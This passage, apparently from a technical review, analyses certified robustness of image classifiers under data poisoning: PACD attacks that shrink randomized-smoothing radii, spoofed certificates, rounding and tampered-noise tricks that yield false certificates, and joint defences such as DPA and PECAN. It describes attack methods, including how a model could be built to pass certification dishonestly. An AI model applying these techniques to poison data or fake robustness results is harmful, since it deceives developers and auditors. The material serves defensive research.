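The rise in accuracy depends on the victim's training method. When Tao and colleagues trained a network on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 images with standard training, its accuracy fell from 94.2% to 75.9%.

They also found that training against larger changes than the model must withstand at test time defends against the attack. If the attacker moved each training image by at most ε, every image within ε of the original lies within 2ε of the poisoned version, so training against changes of up to 2ε covers them all. In practice, slightly less than 2ε worked best. With training changes of up to 14/255 instead of 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack recovered to 48.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell to 80.0%.

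The same reasoning would help little against PACD, which can change a CIFAR-10 training image by more than any radius certified at σ = 0.25.

Tao and colleagues measured robustness by attacking the networks, so their results don't show what would happen to certified radii. An attacker might be able to shrink the radii of a smoothed classifier while keeping its accuracy high, but PACD's objective doesn't require accuracy to stay high.

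### Which attacks spare accuracy

Only two of these attacks reduced robustness while leaving accuracy intact on the same images. They are Lorenz and colleagues' direct attack with the added accuracy goal and Tao and colleagues' attack on adversarial training.

| Attack | Images that lose robustness | Accuracy on those images | Accuracy on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACD | Unaltered images of the target class | Falls for the smoothed classifier; not reported for the base classifier | Not reported |
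| Lorenz and colleagues, direct attack with accuracy goal | Images with the trigger | Intact | Intact |
| Lorenz and colleagues, random-label poisoning | Images with the trigger | Falls sharply | Nearly intact |
| Li and colleagues, tampered denoiser | Images with the trigger | Falls sharply without certification; not reported for the smoothed classifier | Nearly intact without certification |
| Tao and colleagues, with adversarial training | Unaltered images of all classes | Rises | No other images |

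## Why a certificate from a poisoned model is still valid

A certificate computed on a PACD-poisoned model is as valid as one computed on a clean model. Poisoning gives the developer a different base classifier with smaller radii, and CERTIFY measures those smaller radii correctly.

### The argument, premise by premise

The validity of a certificate rests on four premises:

1. The smoothing theorem holds for every base classifier, however the developer trained it, because the proof by Cohen and colleagues uses only the share of noisy copies that receive each label.
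2. The base classifier stays the same while CERTIFY runs. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, point out that its output must not depend on earlier inputs or outputs. Their counterexample returns one label for the first million calls and the other label from then on. CERTIFY makes about 100,000 calls, so it would see perfect agreement and report the largest radius it can, and the label would later flip.
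3. The noise is Gaussian with the stated σ, and the defender draws it independently of the classifier.
4. The lower bound on pA follows from the vote count. If the draws are independent, the count has a binomial distribution, and standard statistics give a bound that is too high with probability at most 0.001.

It follows that, if CERTIFY returns a label and a radius, the smoothed classifier returns that label everywhere within the radius, with 99.9% confidence.

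PACD breaks none of these premises. The attacker changes training images, which changes the weights, but training ends before CERTIFY starts, so the weights are fixed by then. The attacker also has no influence on the noise.

The 0.1% chance of error comes from the noise draws, not the choice of training set. Even if an attacker wrote the weights by hand, knowing how CERTIFY works, the chance of overstating the radius on a given image would be at most 0.1%, as long as the defender drew fresh noise afterwards. This leaves aside rounding errors, which are discussed below. A developer who certifies 500 test images should expect at most 0.5 false certificates, whether the training data is clean or poisoned.

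### What a valid certificate leaves open

A certificate can be valid even when the label is wrong. A classifier that always returns "ship" gets the largest possible radius even on pictures of frogs. Some poisoned networks come close to this, confidently predicting wrong labels that are still certified.

CERTIFY measures only the network it is given, so a valid certificate does not imply that clean training data would have given the same radius. A guarantee that covers changes to the training set needs a joint certificate, which rests on a different theorem.

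The certificate also applies only to one set of weights. If the developer retrains or fine-tunes the network, premise 1 still holds, but the vote shares change and the old radii no longer apply. Poisoning can make these changes larger. When Mehra and colleagues trained five networks with MACER on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the ACR of the "ship" class had a standard deviation of 0.05 across clean networks and 0.11 across poisoned ones.

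Even the guarantee of a constant prediction applies only to the ideal smoothed classifier, whose votes can't be counted exactly. For everyday use, Cohen and colleagues provide a procedure called PREDICT that needs less computation. It takes a vote over perhaps 100 noisy copies of the input and returns a label only if the lead is clear. A test-time attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can push the vote so close to a tie that PREDICT will often abstain, even though the smoothed classifier's label hasn't changed.

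### Are the guarantees "meaningless"?

In experiments by Mehra and colleagues, the reported radii still tracked the model's robustness well after poisoning. The radii shrank, and test-time attacks on the same models succeeded with much smaller changes to the input. The guarantees would be meaningless if the radii had stopped tracking robustness, so these results don't support the paper's statement that the guarantees of robust training methods "become meaningless when the dataset is poisoned".

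They also describe the guarantees as "useless" when the attacker may make larger changes to the training images. This is easier to defend, because it refers to how small the radii are. An average radius of 0.059 is almost no help to a system that has to withstand changes of length 0.25, even if the radius is valid. Their introduction is the most accurate, where they say that the attack compromises the guarantees "achievable" from robust training, since the developer loses the larger radii that clean data would have supported.

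Since the certifier still works, the developer needs to repair the training data, not the certifier. Running CERTIFY with more noisy copies or a stricter α won't restore the radius, because poisoning has changed the classifier's votes on those copies.

### Is a small radius harmless if the developer can see it?

One might object that an honest small radius harms nobody. The developer sees that the model is weak and doesn't rely on it.

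The objection is partly right. If a system certifies each input during use and requires a minimum radius, the poison causes extra abstentions rather than silent errors. But many systems never compute a radius during use. They can run PREDICT, which returns a label without a radius. On ImageNet, PREDICT with 100 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per image, and CERTIFY took 110 seconds. A developer who deploys PREDICT sees the radii only in offline tests.

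In offline evaluation, an average over all classes can hide the damage. If the nine untargeted classes kept their radii, the attack on Gaussian augmentation would lower the average certified radius over all ten CIFAR-10 classes by only 0.046.

Even a developer who looks at ships separately needs to know what the radius should have been to notice the loss. The ACR for ships was 0.379 after the attack on MACER, compared with 0.593 after clean MACER training. Without the clean figure, 0.379 would look unremarkable, because Zhai and colleagues measured 0.416 over all classes with Gaussian augmentation.

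The poisoned model remains easier to attack even after the developer notices the damage. Retraining on the same data produces another weak model, and switching to another of the three training methods doesn't solve the problem because the poison transfers between them. The developer has to find clean data, accept the weaker model or set up a fallback.

### What to compare the radius with

The best reference is a model trained on trusted data with the same architecture, training method and σ. However, a developer with enough trusted data to train such a model could deploy it instead. A smaller trusted set is more realistic, but a network trained on fewer images will usually have smaller radii, so comparing against it can make a poisoned model look normal.

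Random variation between networks can also hide the effect of poisoning. For ships under MACER at σ = 0.5, Mehra and colleagues report an ACR of 0.759 on clean data and 0.521 on poisoned data, each with a standard deviation of 0.11 across networks. The expected gap between one clean network and one poisoned network is therefore only about 1.5 times its own standard deviation. Assuming Gaussian variation, the poisoned network would have the higher ACR in about 6% of such comparisons. Training several networks of each kind would make the comparison more reliable, but would take several times as much computation.

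A radius below the reference doesn't prove that anyone attacked the data. The watermarking baseline, which involves no optimization, also reduced the "ship" ACR at σ = 0.25, by 10% with Gaussian augmentation, 12% with SmoothAdv and 18% with MACER. Ordinary defects in a batch of images might have similar effects.

Earlier versions of the model are a reference that is easier to obtain. If one class loses much of its radius just after the developer adds a new batch of images, that batch is worth inspecting. This comparison works only if the earlier version was clean. An attacker who poisons the data gradually, or from the start, also lowers the radii of the earlier versions. Developers also tend to change the network or its training settings between versions, which changes the radii even without poisoning.

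The other classes in the same model cost nothing to use as a reference, but certified robustness differs widely between classes even on clean data. In their 2025 work on worst-class robustness, Jin and colleagues certified ResNet-110 models on 500 CIFAR-10 test images, 50 from each class:

| Training method | σ | Radius | Certified, all classes | Certified, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.25 | 0.12 | 68.0% | 42% |
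| Gaussian augmentation | 0.25 | 0.5 | 42.8% | 20% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 0.12 | 69.4% | 42% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50.0% | 22% |
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 23.4% | 2% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.5 | 1.0 | 31.0% | 2% |

Each class has 50 images, so a single image counts for two percentage points, and picking the lowest of ten noisy figures exaggerates the gap somewhat. The gap is still far too large to be due to chance alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 37.2% of images were certified at radius 0.15, but only 2% in the worst class.

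Comparing classes would probably reveal the attack in PACD's strongest result, where poisoning with Gaussian augmentation left at most 12% of ships with a radius of 0.5 or more, compared with 20% for the worst clean class in the table. It would probably not reveal the attack on MACER, which left 72% of ships with a correct certificate. Ships were an easy class to begin with, and an attacker can do considerable damage to an easy class before it looks worse than the naturally weak ones.

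Training methods that even out certified accuracy across classes might make this check more sensitive. Jin and colleagues add a penalty based on the confusion matrix, which records how often the smoothed classifier mistakes each class for another. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25, fine-tuning with this penalty raised the worst class's certified accuracy from 32% to 42% and left overall certified accuracy at 60.0%. However, the method computes the confusion matrix on the training images. If the poisoned images are easy to classify, as in the linear case, the penalty would not make training focus more on the damaged class.

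Mehra and colleagues did not test whether a developer could detect the poison by comparing radii with any of these references.

### Large radii for altered images

Certificates can also mislead in attacks other than data poisoning. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) alter a test image so that the smoothed classifier gives it a wrong label with a large certified radius. They call the result a spoofed certificate.

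The Shadow Attack replaces the usual limit on the l2 length of the change with penalties on changes that are rough, shift the overall colour of the image, or affect the red, green and blue values differently. The resulting changes are mostly smooth lightening and darkening, which can be very large in l2 distance and still look natural. The attacker adjusts the change until the base classifier gives the same wrong label to as many as possible of 400 noisy copies of the image. This moves the image into the region of the wrong class, far from any boundary.

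On images for which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, the version of the attack that may change the three colours separately always succeeded. The table gives the mean certified radii:

| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
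| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger radii than natural ones at every noise level, so a system that accepts only large radii would not filter them out. On ImageNet, the altered images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels. However, to save computation, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for ImageNet, and trying more might have produced larger radii.

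All four premises hold in this attack. The prediction is constant within the stated distance of the altered image, so the certificate is "still technically correct", as Ghiasi and colleagues write, although Mehra and colleagues describe the attack as producing an incorrect certificate. The original image lies outside that distance, so its label can differ. A large radius does not show that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the image.

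*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the same point about small changes. An adversarial image can have a certificate too, so certificates cannot separate clean inputs from altered ones. The paper also shows that an attacker can use a certified radius to rule out changes that are too small to work, which narrows the search. An attack that uses certificates found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and cut the median size of the change by more than 10%.

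### Rounding errors that produce false certificates

The proof of the smoothing theorem uses exact real numbers, but computers round them, which can produce a false certificate. In single precision, a number has about seven significant decimal digits.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for images that lie just inside a certified radius but get a different label. They moved each image by the certified radius towards the nearest point on the decision boundary, then tried many variations in the last digits. For randomly generated linear classifiers, this succeeded about half the time when they measured the size of the change with ordinary rounding, and about 5% of the time when they used a guaranteed upper bound on its size. Most of these violations were extremely small. In one MNIST example, the certified radius and the size of the change that flipped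 the label agreed to 15 digits.

They also report a success rate of up to 21% against randomized smoothing, but this is weak evidence that rounding was the cause. The 21% came from an experiment with σ = 7 and only 100 noisy copies per image. With 10,000 copies, the rate fell to 4.8%, and at σ = 1 it was 0.05%. Unlike rounding errors, sampling errors would shrink like this as the number of copies grows.

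Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the attack on smoothing and suggest two possible reasons. The attack counted a label as changed whenever a simple majority of noisy copies flipped, without checking that the majority was large enough to rule out chance. It also tried 1,000 variations of each image, which made a chance flip more likely. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein leave for future work the question of how their success rates relate to the method's permitted error probability.

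Voráček and Hein then built an example in which rounding breaks smoothing. Their base classifier takes one pixel value x, subtracts a fixed number a, adds a back, and returns class 1 if the result is exactly x. In exact arithmetic the result would always be x, but rounding often changes the last digits. It almost never does so when x was itself produced by adding noise to a.

They set a to 210/255 and σ to 0.5. All 100,000 noisy copies of the value 210/255 received class 1, which gave a certified radius of 1.26 with a simple statistical bound and 1.9 with the bound that CERTIFY uses. But only 46% of the noisy copies of the value 0 received class 1, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0 there, even though the two values are 0.82 apart, which is less than either certified radius.

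The third premise fails because rounding leaves a faint trace of the original pixel value in each noisy value, which reduces the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images. These traces add up over the thousands of values in a CIFAR-10 image. For an image that is not mostly black, Voráček and Hein can find a neighbour that differs by at most 2/255 in any value. A noisy copy of the first image has less than about a two-in-ten-million chance of being a possible noisy copy of this neighbour, so the votes around one image carry almost no information about the other.

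They used this to build a two-class CIFAR-10 classifier with a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 test images, even though a change of length 1 or less flips the label of each image. A dishonest company could use such a model to pass a certification test if it knew the test images in advance. PACD's attacker does not design the network, and PACD reduces the certified radius rather than overstating it.

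The remedy is to round the noisy image to a coarse grid and draw the rounded values directly from their exact probabilities, which leaves no trace of the original image. The one-pixel example then gets a radius of 0.6, safely below 0.82. The correction added almost no time when Voráček and Hein reused the same noise for every image. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25, the share of images certified at radius 0.5 was 60.0% with the corrected method and 60.2% with the standard one. These results show no sign that floating-point rounding noticeably distorts the certificates of networks not built to exploit it, including PACD's victims.

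### Noise that an attacker controls

An attacker who tampers with the random number generator directly violates the third premise. CERTIFY uses only the labels of the noisy copies, so it cannot detect whether the noise differs from what the defender specified.

Suppose the defender believes that σ is 0.25, but the generator produces noise with a standard deviation of 0.125. A linear classifier whose boundary lies 0.3 from an image should get a radius of 0.3 at any σ. With the weaker noise, the base classifier gives the right label to Φ(0.3/0.125) = Φ(2.4), or 99.2%, of noisy copies. CERTIFY converts this share into a radius of 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.6, twice the true distance.

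The noise can also have the right spread but too little variety. If the generator repeats the same 1,000 noise patterns 100 times, CERTIFY counts 100,000 votes but has only 1,000 independent ones. When all of them agree, it reports a radius of 0.95 at σ = 0.25, although 1,000 votes support only about 0.62. The attacker may also be able to predict the noise before choosing the weights or the test image. The attacker can then look for a case in which these draws give a misleading majority, and the 0.1% limit on errors no longer applies. A defender who reuses noise across images therefore has to keep it secret from anyone who supplies inputs.

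The corrected method of Voráček and Hein does not protect against this attack, because it assumes fair random bits. In their experiments, they took those bits from a standard software library and assumed that they were independent. Defending against tampering requires securing the source of randomness, just as defending against PACD requires securing the training data. A tampered generator can make a weak model appear robust, whereas PACD reduces the model's actual robustness, which CERTIFY still measures accurately.

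## Guarantees that cover poisoned training data

A radius is guaranteed to hold under any limited poisoning of the training data only if the proof covers the whole procedure that turns a training set and a test image into a label, not just one finished network. Such proofs exist, but so far they cover only small amounts of poisoning and require giving up a good deal of accuracy.

### Three guarantees that are easy to confuse

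Write h_D(x) for the label that a classifier trained on the dataset D gives to the input x. Suppose the attacker can make up to r changes to the training set and move the test input by a distance of up to s. A developer might then want any of these guarantees:

- **Test-time certificate:** h_D(x′) = h_D(x) for every input x′ within s of x.
- **Training-set certificate:** h_D′(x) = h_D(x) for every training set D′ within r changes of D.
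- **Joint certificate:** h_D′(x′) = h_D(x) for every such D′ and every such x′.

CERTIFY produces test-time certificates. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) defines the training-set and joint guarantees in much the same way, but also requires the label to be correct.

A joint certificate implies the other two, but the other two together do not imply a joint certificate. For the one-dimensional linear classifier, suppose the attacker can shift each target training point by up to 0.2, and the two classes are further apart than that. The threshold then moves by at most 0.1. Poisoning alone can't change the label of a target test point 0.4 from the clean threshold, so the point has a training-set certificate. It also has a test-time certificate at distance 0.35, because the clean classifier gives it the same label under any change of up to 0.35. After poisoning, however, the threshold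 may be only 0.3 away, and a change of 0.35 can flip the label.

PACD exploits this gap when it shrinks an image's radius without changing its label. A joint certificate closes the gap by guaranteeing that every network the attacker could cause the developer to train gives the same label throughout the distance s, so the attacker can't bring the nearest label change closer than s.

Combining a test-time certificate for the clean classifier with a training-set certificate at every point within s of x would give a joint certificate, since then h_D′(x′) = h_D(x′) = h_D(x). But there are infinitely many such points, and methods for training-set certificates usually handle one input at a time. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) argues that these methods also stop backdoors, assuming the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. That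 assumption is plausible for a meaningless sticker but not for adversarial perturbations, which often fool models trained on clean data.

### What the guarantees assume

No procedure can withstand unlimited poisoning, so each guarantee depends on limits:

- The attacker changes a limited number of training examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, count insertions and deletions. Altering one image counts as two changes, because it removes the original and inserts the altered version.
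- Some guarantees also limit the size of each change, or whether the attacker can change labels. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* sets separate limits on the number of altered examples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label and the change to the test input. Its attacker can replace examples but can't add or remove any.
- The attacker does not control the training procedure. This rules out a contractor who trains the network and plants a backdoor in it.
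- The randomness in training is either fixed or averaged out. Otherwise, two training runs on the same data could give different labels without any attack.

Guarantees can be much stronger when the attacker is more limited, as in Levine and Feizi's version for attackers who can change only labels. This version assumes the images are unaltered, so it can learn image features from the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, half of the test images were certified to keep their correct label against 392 label flips, compared with nine insertions or deletions for the general version. The label-only version gives no protection against PACD, which alters pixels.

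To fix the randomness, Levine and Feizi set the random seed and sort the images before training, so that their original order has no effect. The f-divergence framework instead defines the prediction as an average over the randomness of training.

### Reaching back to the clean data

The definitions start from the clean training set D, but the developer holds a dataset D̃ that may already contain poison, and the test input x̃ may also have been tampered with. A certificate computed from D̃ covers the datasets near D̃, so it helps only if D is one of them.

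It is, as long as the attacker made no more than r changes. Undoing r insertions and deletions takes r deletions and insertions, so if D̃ is within r changes of D, then D is within r changes of D̃. Distances between images are symmetric too. The certificate therefore gives

h_D̃(x̃) = h_D(x),

which means that the developer gets the label that clean data and an unaltered input would have given. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, prove this for their own method. The symmetry matters. If the attacker can only add examples, the way back to the clean set consists of deletions, and a proof that covered only additions would not reach it.

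The developer still has to choose r from outside knowledge, such as how many images came from untrusted sources, because a certificate that tolerates ten changes does not show whether the attacker made five or five hundred.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi's deep partition aggregation (DPA) certifies predictions against changes to the training set. The developer splits the training set into k parts that share no examples, trains one network on each part and uses the label with the most votes as the prediction. Inserting or deleting one training example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

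This requires each example's part to depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned images to parts by their position in a list, inserting one image near the top would shift all the later ones into different parts. Levine and Feizi instead assign each image by summing its pixel values and taking the remainder after division by k. An attacker who knows this rule can choose which part a poisoned image goes into, but each insertion still affects only one part.

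No other information may pass between parts either. Levine and Feizi found that the training code they had adapted scaled every image using statistics from the whole training set, so a single poisoned image could have influenced every network. They changed it to compute the statistics separately for each part. By the same reasoning, starting all the networks from the same pretrained weights would be safe only if the attacker could not have influenced those weights.

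With more parts, a certificate can cover more changed votes, but each network has less training data. The table shows the results for general poisoning. The tolerance is the number of insertions and deletions that a certificate covers. The median tolerance is the number at which half of the test images still have a correct, certified label.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median tolerance |
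|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

On CIFAR-10, nine insertions or deletions amount to four altered images out of 50,000. Splitting the data into more parts lowers the median tolerance, because the networks become too inaccurate to agree by a wide margin. With 1,000 parts, the vote is right on fewer than half of the test images even without poison, so there is no median tolerance. Splitting the data reduces accuracy much less on MNIST, where a network can learn a lot from a few dozen images.

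These figures are conservative in one respect. The certificates allow the attacker to poison the training set differently for each test image, whereas a real attacker has to use the same poisoned set for all of them.

### Adding a test-time certificate to each network

PECAN extends DPA to produce joint certificates. The developer splits the data and trains the networks as before, then runs a test-time certifier on each one. A network's vote is certified if the certifier proves that no change to the input of size up to s can alter it. Otherwise, PECAN treats the vote as an abstention when computing the certificate but still counts it when choosing the label.

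The tolerance follows from counting votes. Let N_y be the number of certified votes for the predicted label y, N_c the number for a rival label c, and N_a the number of abstentions. Suppose the attacker makes r insertions or deletions and moves the test input by at most s.

1. At most r parts change, so at most r networks change.
2. A network that stays the same and has a certified vote gives the same label on the altered input. The label y therefore keeps at least N_y − r votes.
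3. In the worst case, every abstaining network and every changed network votes for c, which then has at most N_c + N_a + r votes.

If ties go to y, the label survives as long as N_y − r is at least N_c + N_a + r. The attacker will pick the rival with the best chance, so the tolerance is

r = (N_y − N_a − largest N_c) / 2, rounded down.

When ties would go to a rival, one must add 1 to that rival's count before finding the largest count. If the result before rounding is negative, there is no joint certificate at distance s, even for r = 0. If no network abstains, the formula reduces to DPA's. Zhang and colleagues call r a certified radius, but it counts training examples and is different from the distance s.

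Zhang and colleagues' formula can overstate the tolerance when there are more than two classes. It subtracts the certified count of the rival with the most votes overall, including uncertified ones, but another rival may have more certified votes. Suppose 35 of 50 networks have certified votes for "ship", eight have uncertified votes for "truck", and seven have certified votes for "plane". The formula uses the certified count for "truck", which is zero, and gives (35 − 0 − 8)/2, or 13 after rounding down. But 11 changes could leave "ship" with 24 votes and, if the eight uncertified votes also moved to "plane", give "plane" 7 + 8 + 11 = 26. Using the largest certified count among all rivals gives the correct tolerance of 10. The flaw doesn't affect their two-class experiments, but it may have overstated some tolerances in the ten-class ones.

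### An example with 50 parts

In a hypothetical example, PECAN uses 50 networks to classify an image and predicts "ship". All certified votes against "ship" are for "truck", and ties go to "ship".

| Distance s | Certified for "ship" | Certified for "truck" | Abstaining | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 38 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 3 | 27 | None |

As the distance grows, fewer of the networks' votes can be certified. At 0.5, three insertions or deletions could leave "ship" with 25 votes and "truck" with 4 + 18 + 3 = 25, and "ship" wins the tie. A fourth could make "truck" win 26 to 24. At 0.75, "truck" could win 30 to 20 even without poisoning. If ties went to "truck", the tolerance would be 12 changes at the earlier, smaller distance and 2 at 0.5.

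The image's joint radius therefore depends on the number of changes to the training data. It is at least 0.5 against three changes and at least 0.25 against thirteen.

### How much one poisoned example can cost

Poisoning also lowers the tolerance that the developer calculates, but by at most one for each part the attacker affects. At worst, one network's certified vote for "ship" becomes a certified vote for "truck" or an abstention. Either way, "ship" loses one vote and the count against it rises by one, so the difference falls by two and the tolerance falls by one. If the clean tolerance at 0.25 is 13 and the attacker affects five parts, the developer will still calculate a tolerance of at least 8.

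A single smoothed network has no such bound. All 100,000 votes in CERTIFY come from one network trained on the whole training set, so changing one training image changes the weights behind every vote. One changed image in 50,000 will usually make little difference, but the smoothing theorem puts no limit on how far the share of correct votes can fall.

A developer who certifies predictions on data that may already be poisoned may have to reject correct ones, because poisoning can gradually lower the calculated tolerance. Suppose the developer wants to allow for seven changes and the attacker has made exactly seven. The image in the example still gets the right label at distance 0.25, because its clean tolerance was 13. But its calculated tolerance may have dropped to 6, and the developer would then have to reject the prediction. The clean tolerance has to be at least 2r to guarantee a usable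 certificate after r changes. Published results computed on clean training sets don't include this drop in tolerance.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might try to make PECAN abstain. PACD does the same kind of damage to ordinary certificates, but with PECAN the damage per changed part is bounded.

### Using smoothing inside the ensemble

PECAN needs a test-time certifier that is never wrong. Zhang and colleagues mainly use CROWN-IBP, a bound-based certifier with a matching training method. A developer who wants the larger l2 radii of randomized smoothing could run CERTIFY on each network instead, but each run has a small chance of error.

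With 50 networks and an error probability of 0.1% each, the chance that at least one certificate is false could be as high as 5%. The standard remedy is to divide a total error probability of 0.1% among the networks, giving each one 0.002%. This Bonferroni correction holds even when the errors are related, so the developer could use the same noisy copies for every network. With 100,000 copies per network, the correction lowers the largest radius that CERTIFY can report only slightly, from about 3.81σ to about 3.70σ.

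Computation is a bigger problem. Cohen and colleagues reported that one network took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so 50 networks would take more than 12 minutes per image. Each network would also have to learn to classify noisy images from only 1,000 examples.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) offers a combination that needs less computation and pools all the votes. For each vote, the developer picks one of the N networks at random and gives it a noisy copy of the image. Since R insertions or deletions affect at most R networks, the probability of picking a changed network is at most q = R/N. The paper treats votes from changed networks as lost and applies the usual Gaussian bound to the rest.

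With two classes, this leads to an explicit radius. Let p be the share of all votes that go to the top label. In the worst case, every draw from a changed network had been a vote for that label. Among the remaining draws, its share is then (p − q)/(1 − q), and moving the image reduces that share exactly as in ordinary smoothing. The label keeps its majority up to the distance

σ · [Φ⁻¹((p − q)/(1 − q)) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − q)))].

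Without poison, q is 0 and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.95, σ = 0.25 and 50 networks, it gives these radii:

| Insertions or deletions | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 13 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.10 |

Only p has to be estimated, so there is a single 0.1% chance of error to account for, and 100,000 runs are enough for the whole ensemble. A large p is hard to get, though. Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 networks, each trained on a fiftieth of the data, were right on only 56% of test images even without noise. An easy image might still reach a p of 95%, but many would not. The paper tests the combination with 100 parts on CIFAR-10 and with 100 and 130 parts on MNIST.

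### How well PECAN worked

Zhang and colleagues' clearest comparison uses EMBER, a malware detection dataset, instead of images. Its training set contains 600,000 software files, each described by 2,351 features. The attacker alters 0.1% of the training files, then changes up to three features of a malicious file at test time so that it passes as harmless.

The table compares PECAN with defences that certify against either the training-time or the test-time part of this attack, but not both. CROWN-IBP is a single network with test-time certificates. DPA and PECAN abstain unless a prediction's certificate covers 600 altered training files.

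| Defence | Type of certificate | Altered malware: wrong | Altered malware: correct | Altered malware: abstained | Ordinary test files: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 67.2% | 32.8% | – | 98.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | Test-time | 6.6% | 28.9% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| DPA | Training-set | 33.9% | 41.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% |
| PECAN | Joint | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 42.4% |

DPA classified a third of the altered malware as benign, with a valid training-set certificate. By its theorem, training on clean data would have produced the same wrong labels. Either changing the three features causes networks trained on clean data to misclassify those files, or the networks would have misclassified them even without the change. In the first case, the assumption that triggers fail without poisoned training data is false.

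PECAN's remaining 2.2% of errors are also consistent with its guarantee, since a joint certificate guarantees the label that clean data would have given, whether or not that label is correct. Its advantage over CROWN-IBP alone is less certain than it appears in the table, because CROWN-IBP's error rate had a standard error of about two percentage points over repeated runs and Zhang and colleagues ran PECAN only once.

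With this guarantee, PECAN gives a correct, certified answer on only 42% of ordinary files, because certification requires a large voting margin. Altering 600 training files takes 1,200 deletions and insertions, so with 3,000 networks the margin must be at least 2,400 votes. At least 2,700 networks (90%), each trained on about 200 files, must therefore cast certified votes for the same label. When Zhang and colleagues made PECAN answer every time, certified or not, it was right on 89% of ordinary files but let through 25% of the altered malware.

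The image experiments provide less evidence. On a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the training images and put an 8 × 8 patch on the test images. PECAN mislabeled 0.9% of the patched images, compared with 6.2% for DPA and 95.5% for an undefended network, but it abstained on about three quarters of them. On MNIST, the setting they chose for PECAN made it identical to DPA, so that result is not evidence about joint certificates.

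### Small radii and high costs

None of PECAN's experiments certified l2 radii like the ones PACD shrinks. The closest test on CIFAR-10 allowed every pixel value to change by up to 2/255. A certificate for this test also covers all changes with an l2 length of up to 2/255, a radius of only about 0.008, compared with an ACR of about 0.5 for ships under clean smoothing.

The amount of poison covered is just as limited, because the tolerance can't exceed half the number of parts. With 50 parts, the guarantee covers at most 25 insertions or deletions, or 12 altered images, whereas PACD alters about 4,500 images.

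Training 50 or 100 small networks on CIFAR-10 took 0.6 hours on one graphics processor, and training the 3,000 networks for MNIST took 10.5 hours. Certifying an image with CROWN-IBP takes seconds, but larger networks need a stronger certifier. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one such certifier would take 42 minutes per image for 100 ResNets on Tiny-ImageNet.

Some of the loss may be avoidable. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each network more data by using each training example in several networks, with a planned overlap. Zhang and colleagues suggest using this in PECAN. Further improvement may be limited. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs n clean examples for accurate predictions, a training set of size M can tolerate poison only in proportion to M/n. If so, DPA is already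 within a constant factor of the best possible training-set defence, provided its networks learn from as few examples as possible. Larger tolerances would then have to come mainly from networks that need less data.

Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, rule out certified defences for security products because the current loss of accuracy is too great when each harmless file flagged as malware interrupts a customer's work. They add that malicious samples are often too scarce to divide among many networks.

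## Adding noise to the training set, and bounding training itself

Randomized smoothing can also give guarantees about poisoned training data if the developer adds noise to the training set as well as to the test image. The smoothing theorem holds for any function f of a noisy input, including one that takes a whole training set and a test image, trains a network and returns a label. Other methods skip the noise and compute limits on every network that poisoned data could produce. Neither approach has yet guaranteed robustness to an attack as large as PACD.

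### Flipping labels at random

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) treats training and prediction as a single function and adds noise to the training labels. In a two-class problem, the method flips each training label with probability q, trains a classifier on the result and predicts by majority vote over all possible combinations of flips. If an attacker has already changed a few labels, the random flips partly hide those changes.

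Let p be the share of the vote that the winning label gets. The prediction stays the same under any r label changes as long as

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · log(q/(1 − q))).

With p = 0.99, the formula covers no label changes at q = 0.1, four at q = 0.3 and 19 at q = 0.4. More noise therefore covers more label changes, but only if the vote stays just as lopsided, and at q = 0.5 the labels carry no information.

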